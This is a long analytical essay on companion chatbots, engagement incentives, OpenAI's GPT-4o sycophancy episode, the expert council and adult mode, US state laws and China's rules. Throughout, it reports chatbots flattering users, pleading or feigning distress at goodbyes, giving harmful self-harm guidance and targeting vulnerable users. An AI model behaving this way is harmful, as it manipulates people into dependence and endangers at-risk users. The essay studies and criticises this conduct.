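In the post-mortem, OpenAI writes that people had begun using ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice" in a way it "didn't see as much even a year ago". That may be true of ChatGPT, but some OpenAI staff had seen people use the company's technology this way five years earlier.

In 2020, two years before ChatGPT, Replika ran on a language model that OpenAI supplied to outside developers. Many Replika users fell in love with their companions, according to Artem Rodichev, then the company's head of AI. Steven Adler, who worked on safety at OpenAI, told The New York Times that when Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote on forums that they needed their companions to manage depression or suicidal thoughts. His colleague Gretchen Krueger tested the model with questions about eating disorders and suicide, and it sometimes gave disturbing,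 detailed guidance.

Staff argued about this in memos and on Slack. Krueger and others thought it was risky to let Replika use the model, while their opponents said adults should be free to do what they wanted. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its technology for adult content. Krueger told the newspaper that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks, and that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen."

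She said this with five years' hindsight, and the memos themselves are not public. We also can't tell from the newspaper's account whether the worries about dependence ended the arrangement with Replika or merely preceded its end. Still, OpenAI was in a better position to judge Replika in 2020 than to judge ChatGPT in 2025, because refusing an outside developer meant losing one customer, while making ChatGPT less appealing might have slowed the growth of its main product.

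Companies also lose some of what their employees once knew. Turley joined in 2022, and OpenAI then hired thousands of people, many from technology companies that try to keep users looking at a screen. A memo about Replika would have helped employees choose between versions of GPT-4o only if someone had turned its concerns into a test that a version could fail. This was feasible by 2025, since Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

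### A safer model that some users disliked

GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. After another update in October, OpenAI reported that work with more than 170 mental health experts had reduced undesirable responses in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. The nonprofit Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it could miss harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. The MIT lab behind the earlier study also found a significant improvement in simulated crises, but the model still faltered when people described feeling addicted to chatbots.

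OpenAI tried to retire GPT-4o when it released GPT-5. Some users found the new model cold and felt that they had lost a friend, and after widespread protest the company quickly restored the old model for paying subscribers. Fortune (2025) reports that in October Altman said changes made in response to mental health concerns had left ChatGPT "restrictive" and "less enjoyable". He promised a version that behaved "more like what people liked about 4o".

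Complaints like these are difficult for a company to interpret. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt and later helped him manage chronic pain and repair his relationship with his parents. He cried when he learned that OpenAI planned to remove it. A user who neglected their family to talk to the same model might have sent OpenAI much the same complaint.

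In a question-and-answer session in late October, Altman said that GPT-4o was "causing some users harm that they really didn't want", but promised to keep it available to paying adults for the time being. OpenAI removed it on February 13, 2026. The company publicly cited declining use, with only 0.1% of users still choosing GPT-4o on a given day. Fortune (2026) puts that at about 100,000 people, while the Journal estimated that it could be several hundred thousand. People briefed on the decision told the Journal that OpenAI had also found it hard to contain the model's potential for harm.

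### "Healthy engagement" and Code Orange

OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement". Hannah Wong, a spokesperson, told The New York Times that the company is building ChatGPT to help people thrive and reach their goals. She said the company also watches whether they return, "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to."

For most users this is probably right. Someone who asks ChatGPT for help with spreadsheets every morning would stop if the help were bad. But someone who has tried to quit and failed also returns every morning, and the return rate counts both the same way. To find out whether engagement is healthy, OpenAI would need a second measure that can get worse while engagement rises, such as the share of regular users who say they have tried and failed to cut down. Its estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened attachment could be that measure if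 the company published it for every new model.

In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. Four employees told the newspaper that he described "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and said that the new, safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

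Only the phrase about competitive pressure is a direct quotation. If Turley himself called the new version safer and asked staff to win users back, the message would be good evidence that he saw a trade-off between safety and growth. But if he wrote only that the new model wasn't connecting, and the reporters added that it was safer, he may have been thinking of dull or slow answers. OpenAI could reach the 5% goal harmlessly, by signing up new users or making ChatGPT faster, or it could make ChatGPT more flattering. A team struggling to meet the goal in December would have had a reason to consider all three.

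That month Altman declared a "code red" of his own. According to an Associated Press story in Newsday, he told staff to focus on improving ChatGPT's speed, reliability and personalization and to delay other products. His memo also referred to user signals like those used to train GPT-4o, according to the Journal passage that ziyunli quotes. OpenAI had blamed the April failure on giving such signals too much weight. Using them again isn't necessarily a mistake, since they also help in training a model to avoid bad answers, and by then the company had begun testing for sycophancy.

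### The expert council and adult mode

On October 14, 2025, OpenAI announced a council of eight outside experts in fields such as psychology, psychiatry and human-computer interaction. According to OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), the council would advise, ask questions and help define healthy interactions with AI, but "We remain responsible for the decisions we make". Some members had already advised the company informally on parental controls, where both wanted much the same thing. Their advice influenced which controls OpenAI built first and how it worded messages to parents.

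Within hours of the announcement, Altman wrote on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults, a feature later known as adult mode. He had not warned his staff, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarizes a Journal investigation. He also suggested that erotic content would increase growth and revenue.

When OpenAI briefed the council in January 2026, its members unanimously objected. They argued that AI erotica could lead to unhealthy emotional dependence and that minors would find ways to use it. One member cited users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT. The Decoder describes a unanimous vote, while Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* describes only a unanimous warning. The difference mattered little in practice because the council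 had no power to stop the feature. OpenAI told the members it planned to go ahead. Later that month, when it announced that it was retiring GPT-4o, OpenAI wrote that it was still making progress toward a version for adults.

Some employees shared the council's concerns, warning of compulsive use and of users replacing real relationships with the chatbot. TechRadar reports that Ryan Beiermeister, who led product policy, lost her job soon after she raised concerns about adult mode. OpenAI says her departure was unrelated to those concerns and was about an allegation of discrimination, which she calls "absolutely false".

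The warning about minors was easier to check than the one about dependence. At one point, OpenAI's age-estimation system mistook about 12% of minors for adults. With around 100 million users under 18 each week, that rate would have classified about 12 million of them as adults. OpenAI told the Journal that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system could be foolproof.

In early March, OpenAI postponed adult mode to prioritize work that mattered to more users, including personality, personalization and a more proactive chatbot, according to a spokesperson's statement in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*. Later that month, the company shelved the feature indefinitely. Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reported that OpenAI wanted to study the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding.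 In September, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the feature still had no launch date and that ChatGPT still restricted erotic content.

The council therefore got the outcome it wanted, at least for now, but it's hard to know how much it contributed. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) attributes the reversal to staff and investors as well as advisers. The faulty age checks were also a legal risk. OpenAI had heard the council's objection in January and carried on, so the objection wasn't enough by itself. It may still have given skeptical employees and investors a better argument, and in March OpenAI said it wanted research on emotional dependence, the danger the council had raised.

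OpenAI picked the council and can ignore its advice, as a therapist can with a consultant. A later version of OpenAI's announcement lists six members instead of eight. Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI* names the original members, including Sara Johansen of Stanford. By August 2026 a Dr. Sara Johansen, apparently the same person, was OpenAI's head of mental health and well-being product policy, according to OpenAI's *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI* (2026). An expert may well achieve more as an employee who helps write the policy than as an occasional adviser, but the company then pays her salary and the council has one fewer independent member.

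### Unseen, discounted or accepted?

OpenAI failed to notice how many people were in distress in early 2025 mostly because nobody was searching conversations for signs of it. The company estimated the number within months of starting to look. But the debate in 2020 and the emails in March had given it good reason to look sooner.

The launch of HH is a case of discounting. The decision-makers knew about the testers' objection and treated it as a matter of taste. They withdrew the update within days, which suggests they hadn't known how bad the flattery was, though public ridicule would have hurried them in any case. The treatment of the break reminder and the continued reliance on user ratings also fit this explanation.

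The clearest case of accepted harm is the decision to keep GPT-4o for paying adults, because Altman publicly acknowledged the harm while promising to keep the model. He also had a respectable reason, since people like Estrella believed the model had saved their lives. The return to GG in April is a borderline case. OpenAI knew GG was too sycophantic and kept it for its other abilities, but may have considered sycophancy irritating rather than dangerous. Adult mode would have been another case if OpenAI had released it after the council's warning. Code Orange can't be assigned to any of the three categories without the full text of the message.

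The leaked guidelines for Meta's unprompted messages name retention as a purpose, but the passages that news outlets quoted don't show whether anyone at Meta objected or, if so, what answer they got.

All of these records are a selected sample. Employees are more likely to call a reporter after losing an argument than after winning one. Plaintiffs' lawyers look for documents that damage the defendant, including in the suits by eight US states described in Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant*. If the Model Behavior team had persuaded OpenAI to drop a clingy version in 2024, we might never have heard of it. The company's own accounts are selective in its favor.

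The 42 state attorneys general who subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026 may eventually produce a less selective record. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reports that they demanded records on subjects including sycophancy and user retention. The most informative document would be a complete list of the versions OpenAI tested, with each one's return rate, the testers' objections and the final decision. It would show how often the company gave up higher retention because someone thought a model was bad for its users.

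## Is it enough to correct the model's behavior?

Most oversight of companion AI so far is behavior oversight, meaning outside control of what the model says and does, through tests, required notices or banned conduct. Incentive oversight would be more intrusive, because it would control what the company optimizes, measures, rewards and earns from. Behavior is also easier to observe. Anyone with an account can test how a chatbot responds to a goodbye, but state attorneys general had to subpoena OpenAI for its records on retention. If behavior oversight can prevent the harm by itself, there is little reason to interfere with a company's targets or bonuses.

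### Developers' own tests and rules

In October 2025, OpenAI introduced a test called Emotional Reliance, in which a language model checks ChatGPT's replies against the company's policy on unhealthy dependence or attachment. By November, OpenAI had made emotional reliance one of the baseline checks it runs before releasing a model.

OpenAI reported in *Helping people when they need it most* that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at avoiding unhealthy emotional reliance. A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a test of emotional reliance for users under 18. GPT-6 Astra also improved in the five other areas that OpenAI tests for teenagers, most of all on eating disorders and on age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges.

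OpenAI builds these tests from some of its most difficult real conversations, and warns that the scores don't measure how often bad replies occur in ordinary use. The newer model handles hard cases better, but we can't tell from the scores whether any teenager has become less dependent on ChatGPT.

OpenAI also has written rules that its models should not encourage exclusive or dependency-forming relationships with users of any age. If the company knows or predicts that a user is under 18, the model should also refuse romantic role-play and avoid presenting itself as a substitute for real-world relationships. Separately from the model, ChatGPT encourages teenagers to take a break during long sessions.

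These checks have gaps. OpenAI writes the policy, picks the conversations and supplies the grader, so outsiders have to trust its judgment about what is unhealthy. A grader that looks for forbidden replies can also miss dependence that builds over months of friendly messages, each of them harmless. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) mentions new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health, which should catch some of this. And a model that behaves well as an assistant may behave worse when it plays a companion, the situation Liao and colleagues tested.

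### The laws in California, Washington and Oregon

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) was the first US law on companion chatbots with special protections for minors. It mostly requires notices, such as a reminder every three hours for minors to take a break. An earlier draft also included a duty to take reasonable steps to stop companions from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging more use, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Trade groups including TechNet opposed the bill, and the final law omits this duty. Legislators also removed a requirement for third-party audits, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*.

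Washington and Oregon passed laws in March 2026 that do restrict how companion AI can keep users engaged. *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) compares the laws in all three states, and *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (Morgan Lewis, 2026) explains the penalties.

| | California SB 243 | Washington HB 2225 | Oregon SB 1546 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
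| Notice that the companion is AI | When a user could mistake it for a person | For everyone, at the start and every three hours | When a user could mistake it for a person |
| Minors with extra protection | Those the company knows about | Those the company knows about, and users of chatbots directed to minors | Those the company knows about or has reason to suspect |
| Reminders for these minors | Take a break, every three hours | The companion is AI, every hour | Take a break, every three hours |
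| Ban on guilt or distress at a goodbye | No | Yes, for these minors | Yes, for these minors |
| Damages in private lawsuits | At least $1,000 per violation | Actual losses, which a court may triple | At least $1,000 per violation |

All three laws also require companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. In Washington, the attorney general can sue as well, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026).

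Washington has the longest list of forbidden conduct. Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) requires companies to take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" that start or prolong an emotional relationship with a minor. It gives eight examples:

- reminding the minor to come back for emotional support or companionship
- excessive praise designed to create attachment or prolong use
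- imitating a romantic relationship
- simulated distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when the minor wants to end a conversation, use the companion less or delete the account
- output designed to isolate the minor from family or friends, or to make the companion their only source of emotional support
- encouraging the minor to keep things from parents or other trusted adults
- statements designed to discourage breaks, or suggestions that the minor needs to return often
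- asking for gifts or purchases as if the relationship depended on them

Adults in Washington get the notices and the suicide procedure, but the law still allows a company to do any of these things to them, including having a companion beg them to stay. The woman who told Chen and Hiniker that a character had threatened suicide when she tried to leave was an adult, so the ban would probably not have helped her.

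In September 2026, California's governor signed a further law, named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after ChatGPT gave him tips. It limits how long minors can use chatbots and requires companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). OpenAI supported the law. A time limit is crude, but it restricts total use, however the companion encourages it.

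### Lange's argument about conflict of interest

The philosopher Benjamin Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that correcting what a model says can leave the underlying problem in place. A fiduciary is someone who has power over another person's interests and must use it for that person's benefit, such as a trustee who manages a child's inheritance. Lange thinks a company that runs an AI assistant is in this position once people have used the assistant for a long time and come to rely on it. As it applies to companion AI, his argument has five steps:

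1. The company controls the features that affect the user, including the model's training, personality and memory.
2. The company gains when engagement rises.
3. What raises engagement often differs from what is good for the user.
4. By designing a product that acts as if it cares about the user, the company has taken on a duty to put the user's interests first.
5. Correcting the model's replies changes none of this, so the company makes its next decision under the same conflict of interest.

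The company's control is hard to dispute. A user can adjust a few settings or leave, but can't inspect the training data or see why a reply changed after an update. Lange excludes models that people run on their own computers, where the developer no longer has this control.

He objects to only some of the measures that a company might try to raise. There is no conflict if the company trains its model to increase the share of users who report sleeping better after three months. A satisfaction score is an imperfect guide to what is good for someone, so relying on it is at first only a question of competence. It becomes disloyal if the company learns that flattery raises the score and keeps using it because a correction would reduce engagement. The conflict is clearest when the company optimizes retention or revenue directly.

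The claim that engagement and welfare often diverge has less support. Lange argues that they often do in commercial assistants because engagement is also what the company optimizes. That explains why they might diverge, but not how often they do. In the trial by OpenAI and MIT, the engaging voice raised use without raising dependence, and much of Chai's gain in retention probably came from better writing. But the argument requires only that some cases be harmful, because a company that cares only about retention has no reason to distinguish them from the harmless ones.

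Many companies would deny having taken on a duty, since their terms of service usually describe the product as entertainment. Lange replies that a company can take on a duty through design, and that courts have recognized such duties even when the contract disclaims them. The argument is more convincing for a companion that tells a lonely user it will always be there than for one that role-plays as a pirate.

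Suppose bad publicity leads a company to stop its companion AI from pleading with users to stay when they say goodbye. A month later, the same managers have the same retention target, and they decide what replaces the plea, which side effects to measure and whether 60 worried emails a week are a lot. The new goodbye may be fine, but users have no more reason than before to trust the managers who chose it.

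Lange concludes that the company must remove the conflict, keep it from influencing decisions about users, or stop the conflicted activity. His proposals include separating the teams responsible for engagement from those that design the features affecting users.

### Can a conflict be wrong if nobody is harmed?

Lange thinks so. Suppose a trustee invests $100,000 of a child's inheritance in a restaurant that the trustee partly owns. The restaurant does well and the child ends up with $120,000. The trustee has still acted wrongly, because the child was entitled to a decision made for the child's benefit, and this one was made partly for the trustee's.

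A company might test two chatbot replies to a user who is leaving, a friendly goodnight and a plea to stay, and keep the goodnight because it brought more users back. Nobody is harmed, but only by luck, because the company would have chosen the plea if that had brought more users back.

Lange isn't entirely clear about when the wrong begins. He writes that a conflict of interest breaches loyalty whether or not it causes harm, but also that a loyal company can have a commercial interest in engagement. The most sensible reading is that the wrong begins when the interest shapes decisions about users, because otherwise every subscription business would be disloyal from the start.

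Even on that reading, it doesn't follow that a government should step in. People wrong each other in many ways that the law ignores, and a regulator with a small staff might reasonably start with products that hurt someone. Lange presents his account as a complement to regulation, not as a proposal for it. To persuade a regulator who cares only about harm, he would need to show that leaving a conflict in place is likely to cause more harm.

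### When the pressure moves elsewhere

If a law bans one way of keeping users, a company that still has to meet its retention target could substitute another.

Suppose 40% of an app's users normally come back the next day. If the companion pleads with users when they say goodbye, 42% come back. An evening notification ("I keep thinking about what you told me") would raise the rate to 41.8% on its own, but it works on the same lonely users, so the two together reach only 42.1%. While the companion pleads, the notification would add only 0.1 percentage points, so nobody builds it. Once the law bans pleading, the notification would add 1.8 points.

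The ban on the plea has made the notification 18 times as valuable to the company. If over-attachment affects 20 users in 10,000 with neither tactic, 60 with the plea and 50 with the notification, then a company that switches from the plea to the notification prevents only 10 of the 40 extra cases the plea causes. That is an improvement, but an audit of goodbyes would record complete success because it wouldn't cover notifications.

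Washington's list covers messages that prompt a minor to return for companionship, which would probably include the notification. The company might then charge for memory. "Mia will forget you tonight unless you upgrade" looks like a request for money to maintain the relationship, which the law forbids. A price list with "Long-term memory, $5 a month" probably doesn't count as one, although a girl who has told Mia about her mother's illness may feel much the same pressure to pay.

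A companion could also say that it has one more thing to tell the user before they go. That tactic kept people chatting longest in the experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, and it expresses no distress, loneliness or guilt. A regulator could argue that it discourages breaks. The eight techniques are only examples, so a court could also extend the ban to unlisted tactics. But Gluck points out that the wording on breaks could cover many kinds of engagement, which makes it hard for companies to know what is banned. It is hard to write a rule that is broad enough to cover new tactics and precise enough to follow easily.

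A company could also try to avoid a law altogether. The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) defines a companion as a system that remembers users, asks them unprompted questions about emotional topics and keeps up a personal dialogue. A system apparently has to do all three, so a company might argue that the law doesn't cover a companion that never asks such questions.

The bans in Washington and Oregon start in January 2027, so nobody can yet say how companies will respond. The nearest evidence is Williams and colleagues' booking experiment, in which filtering the training data replaced one harmful behavior with another. No manager chose the new behavior, but the result shows how a system that still receives the same reward can get around a correction.

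Substitution can also be harmless. If pleading is illegal, a company might invest in better writing instead. The outcome depends partly on which alternative is cheapest, and a notification costs much less than a better model.

### The case for regulating behavior alone

Suppose a charity and an advertising company each run a companion that sends the same lonely man the same plea to stay. He loses an hour of sleep with either one, and he would be equally well off with either if both said "Goodnight" instead. On this view, a product's behavior is what harms people, so a regulator should test the behavior and not examine the company's motives. A researcher can send an app 200 goodbyes and publish the results, and the company can repeat the test if it disagrees. Motives are much harder to establish, because even the staff may not know why a feature survived five rounds of testing.

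This is an objection to the last step of Lange's argument, that the remaining conflict matters even after the company has corrected the replies. Lange could answer that the two companions are alike only on the day of the test, and that the company with more to gain from pleading is more likely to bring it back in another form. He also doesn't need to prove a motive to show a conflict, because retention targets and the bonuses that depend on them are usually written down.

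But other parts of his account depend on the company's reasons. He accepts that a company may limit its monitoring of conversations to protect privacy, but not to avoid finding out about harm. The software could be identical in both cases, and he would rely on the company's documents to tell them apart.

Some of the new behavior laws also depend on a company's intent, which is hard to prove. Oregon bans rewards given "with the purpose of" reinforcing behavior or maximizing time, and three of Washington's eight examples include the word "designed". A company could claim that its chatbot's praise for a teenager was meant to be kind. The rules on goodbyes are easier to enforce, because a regulator only has to find the simulated distress.

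Another objection is that companies can produce harmful behavior without any interest in retention, which weakens the link between the company's gain and the harm to users. A charity that trained its companion on users' ratings could still end up with a companion that flatters them. Lange accepts the point about training, but adds that earning revenue from attention gives a company a further reason to encourage such behavior. He could also say that the charity has less to lose by fixing the problem once it finds out. That seems right, but the charity would still have to find the problem, so behavior tests would be needed even if every engagement incentive were removed.

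Reputation and liability also give reason to doubt that companies gain from harmful engagement. Baker Botts' *Oregon SB 1546* counts 78 chatbot bills in 27 states in 2026, and argues that once any user can sue for damages, a company must "prevent or pay". OpenAI already faces a group of mental health cases that a California court has combined into one proceeding. If a chatbot's plea for the user to stay is likely to cost more in damages than it earns, a profit-seeking company will remove it, and the company's interests will match the user's without anyone inspecting its targets.

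But lawsuits tend to follow disasters. A man who gradually stops seeing his friends over a year may never connect this with his AI companion, and would struggle to prove the link if he did. Lange points out that such harm is hard to notice in a single conversation, but the company can see it in data from many users. Liability can discourage a company from looking, since a study showing that 3% of its users were over-attached would be useful to anyone who sued.

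The objection I find hardest to answer is that many adults want the attachment.

A widower who talks to a companion for an hour every evening may know exactly what it is and still prefer it to television. More engagement may be good for him, which challenges the claim that engagement and welfare often diverge. The state laws restrict manipulative techniques only with minors, which leaves room for such use. Even for minors, California's governor rejected stricter limits in 2025, vetoing a bill he feared could lead to a total ban. Gluck adds that Oregon's limits on what a companion may express could raise First Amendment problems.

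Lange partly agrees with the widower. He imagines a company that makes its assistant push back more often because it believes this is better for users, even though it expects to lose engagement, and that announces the change in advance. Lange thinks the company still wrongs people who had set up the assistant differently, even if it is right about what is good for them, because they never authorized it to make that decision. By this standard, OpenAI had a reason to give paying users their warmer model back.

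Lange would still object if the company used the widower's fondness to justify selecting whatever makes him stay longest. Choosing an hour of conversation doesn't mean the widower chose a goodbye that won an A/B test because lonely people returned after hearing it. The company could tell him about the test when he signs up, but Lange expects such warnings to fail because people forget them or assume the current conversation is an exception. Lange's argument is weaker when an adult specifically asks for a clingy character. If that adult can stop when he wants to, it is hard to see what a regulator would be protecting him from.

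### When behavior rules would be enough

Rules about the model's behavior could be enough for a regulator concerned only with harm, if they met some demanding conditions, but they can never be enough for anyone who thinks deciding under a conflict of interest is wrong in itself.

The tests would have to measure everything that affects the user, including the chat, notifications, memory and prices. They would also need to follow simulated or real users for months and include the kinds of people most at risk. A test with one typical user could miss the problem if the model singles out vulnerable people, as one did in Williams and colleagues' therapy experiment.

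The product would also have to stay the same long enough for the results to be useful. Slingshot tried new instructions for its chatbot over periods of about 48 hours, so a yearly audit could be out of date within days. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and by the end of the month had added safety information about "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model. Regulators would learn little about an always-on agent from testing how a chatbot responds to goodbyes. They would need to repeat their tests after every important change, and companies would have to notify them in advance.

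Penalties would have to exceed what the company gains. Ignoring legal costs, restraint pays when

p × L > G

where G is the extra income from a harmful tactic per affected user, L is the damages if that user sues and wins, and p is the chance of that happening. Suppose pleading earns an app an extra $20 from each affected teenager in Oregon, and a court awards $1,000 to each one who sues successfully. Pleading stops paying only if more than 2% of them do so. If the court counts every plea as a violation and each teenager has heard 50, the award rises to $50,000 and the threshold falls to 0.04%. Morgan Lewis notes that the law doesn't define a violation, so nobody knows which figure is closer.

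Finally, the rules would have to protect everyone who is at risk. California's SB 243 gives extra protection only to users the company knows are minors, which gives a company some reason not to find out users' ages. Oregon's test makes that harder by also including users the company has reason to suspect are minors, but neither test helps adults who can't stop using a companion.

Pleading with users who say goodbye comes closest to meeting these conditions. An outsider can test for it in an afternoon, repeat the test after each update and show a court the exact words. A user's gradual withdrawal from other people is much harder to regulate, because it may involve no forbidden message and the company holds most of the evidence. A regulator could ban the pleading without changing the company's retention target, but would have trouble preventing the withdrawal without knowing what the company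 measures and how it uses the results.

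## How could outsiders oversee a company's incentives?

A good clinical supervisor can see the case, earns nothing from it, and can insist on a change. The same questions apply to outsiders who want to oversee a companion AI company: what can they see, whom do they depend on, and what can they stop?

Lange starts with the company's own duty to eliminate its conflict of interest if it can, keep the conflict from influencing its decisions if it can't, and stop the affected activity if it can do neither. The trustee who partly owns a restaurant could sell her share, let an independent adviser decide whether to invest the child's money in it, or keep the money out of restaurants.

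A companion company could eliminate its conflict of interest only if it stopped benefiting when users return. Lange proposes four measures to neutralize the conflict instead. The company would separate the teams responsible for engagement from those that design what affects users, submit its training and testing to independent review, record the reasons for its decisions, and name the people responsible for them.

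### A launch decision

If the company in the worked example had two million users, the version B goodbye ("Already? I was hoping you'd stay a little longer") would bring back 31,600 more people a day than version A and leave 8,000 more over-attached. Nobody has measured over-attachment, but Rosa, who runs the product, gets a $50,000 bonus if next-day return reaches 41.5%, which only version B would achieve.

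If the company separated its teams, Rosa would keep her target, but designers outside her team would choose the goodbye. They might still pick version B because they like the wording, but not because it raises the return rate. This works only if the designers don't report to Rosa or share the same bonus.

It can also fail because of how the company trains the model. Lange points out that a financial adviser's commission is separate from the advice, but an AI company's engagement measure is closely tied to what it trains the model to do. If Rosa's company has already rewarded the model for keeping people talking, the designers receive a model that pleads, even if the retention team is kept well away from them. Lange doubts that current methods can fully separate the engagement measure from the training, so his measures depend on engineering progress, and the company has to stop if that progress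 doesn't come.

Lange may be too pessimistic about the simplest case, in which a company directly rewards engagement. Meta's researchers could set the weight on heart reactions to zero, and Rosa's company could do the same with a reward for continued chatting. Indirect influences, such as ratings from users who enjoy being flattered, are harder to remove. Lange also doesn't say how much a company would have to stop doing. Rosa's company could stop choosing goodbye messages by how many users return after them and still sell a companion, which would cost far less than closing the app.

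An independent reviewer would ask what version B does to users, and the company would then have to find out. Lange wants people with no commercial tie to a company to review how it monitors harm, with access to its training data, monitoring systems and cost estimates, and authority to publish what they find. With that access, a reviewer could discover the 8,000 extra cases before the launch. But Lange doesn't give reviewers the power to block a launch, so Rosa could overrule them, as OpenAI could overrule its expert council, though publication would make that embarrassing.

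A regulator could use the written record a year later to learn who chose the goodbye and what they had read, but the record wouldn't stop version B either. People write carefully when they expect lawyers to read a document, so Rosa might note only that users found version B warmer. The testing software could produce a more reliable record by automatically saving every version, its return rate, any measure of harm, and which version won.

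Being named as the person responsible gives Rosa a reason to ask about harm, but her bonus discourages her from asking. The company would do better to have someone without the bonus sign off on the launch.

Lange warns that companies may adopt such structures without resolving the conflict. An outsider could check by asking which launches the reviewers have delayed or changed. If they have delayed or changed none in two years, either every launch was harmless or the review is a formality.

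Many companion apps also run on another company's model. Lange assigns duties according to control, so whoever sets the training objective owes loyalty in setting it, and whoever controls the monitoring must look for harm. A reviewer at Rosa's company might trace the clinging to a supplier but have no right to inspect the supplier's training.

### Secrecy, privacy and capture

Outside reviewers can examine a company's reward signals and test results without publishing them, as bank examiners do with bank records. A company will object that this information is a trade secret, and competitors could copy a successful training method if it were made public. Users need to know how many people a feature harmed, and the company can publish that number without revealing its reward formula.

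Privacy is harder to protect, because somebody has to study intimate conversations to find over-attachment. Lange concedes that a company's ability to detect what users can't see is a form of power over them. A questionnaire given to a random sample of users would expose less, and the reviewer could work from the totals.

The reviewer may also come to depend on the company, a problem known as capture. If Rosa's company chooses and pays its reviewer, the reviewer could lose a client by writing a harsh report. Duflo and colleagues (2013) tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. These auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some readings, the auditors reported more truthfully and the factories polluted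 less.

Regulators could assign and pay reviewers for companion AI companies in the same way. The reviewers' findings would be harder to recheck than smoke measurements, which an inspector can repeat the next day, because two competent psychologists may disagree about whether a user is over-attached.

### China's ban on making dependence a goal

China's new measures on human-like AI services directly restrict what a company may aim for. In December 2025 the country's internet regulator, 国家互联网信息办公室 (2025), published a draft that barred companies from making it a design goal to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce addiction and dependence. The final measures, which took effect on July 15, 2026, keep the ban but refer to service goals instead of design goals, according to *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a full Japanese translation by the law firm シティユーワ法律事務所.

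| | Draft, December 2025 | Final measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence as a goal | Banned as a design goal | Banned as a service goal |
| Excessive flattery that induces dependence | No specific ban | Banned where it damages real relationships |
| Measuring dependence | Companies must assess how dependent users are | Companies must be able to warn of excessive dependence |
| Safety assessment | Must cover compliance with the ban on goals | Doesn't list the ban on goals |
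| Regulators' visits | Inspection and audit | Inspection |
| Training on users' chats | Needs separate consent | Needs separate consent only for sensitive personal information |
| Fines set by the measures | None | Up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) |

The change from "design" to "service" may mean little. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) still summarizes the rule as a ban on designing services to induce addiction. The change to the safety assessment may matter more, because companies no longer have to report specifically on whether they comply with the ban.

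A company can also technically obey the ban without changing much. Rosa's target mentions next-day return, and nobody at her company wants users to become dependent. A regulator who read all her documents would find an ordinary business goal. The added ban on excessive flattery is more useful because it also covers what the service does to people, although version B might escape it because it is more wistful than flattering. Version B is better covered by another rule, which requires the service to stop promptly when a user asks to leave and forbids it from continuing the conversation to delay them.

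Zhang Linghan, who heads an AI law institute in Beijing, says there is no measurable standard for when an AI induces addiction (quoted in 冯, 2026, *拟人化互动服务之变*). Technical standards may eventually help. *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) describes a proposal to count a conversation as emotional interaction if it meets two of three conditions: the system recognizes the user's emotions, the results affect its replies, and it shows a structured empathetic style. This would help decide which conversations the rules cover, but not when a companion has made someone dependent.

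Companies must assess the safety of their own services and submit a report when they launch a service or add a related feature, when new technology changes the service substantially, and when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment covers topics including time spent, users' ages, training data and complaints. Provincial regulators review the reports every year and can inspect a company that fails to assess its service properly. Regulators therefore get regular figures on use, but the list of required topics doesn't mention A/B tests, staff targets or bonuses.

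The fines are small. A company with 3,000 subscribers paying $10 a month would earn back the maximum fine in a month, and the maximum applies only when someone's life or health has been harmed. But regulators can also stop new registrations or close a service, and app stores must act against apps that break the rules.

Regulators began using such powers before July. 冯 reports that in May a local office had app stores remove an app called EchoMe after journalists found sexual content and weak age checks. Another app, MoMood, suspended its service to make changes. An industry analyst in the same article says a campaign in Shanghai had removed 14,000 AI characters and agents. On July 20, the national regulator announced a campaign against problems including suggestive characters. None of the cases in the article concerned a retention target.

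### What happened to the users

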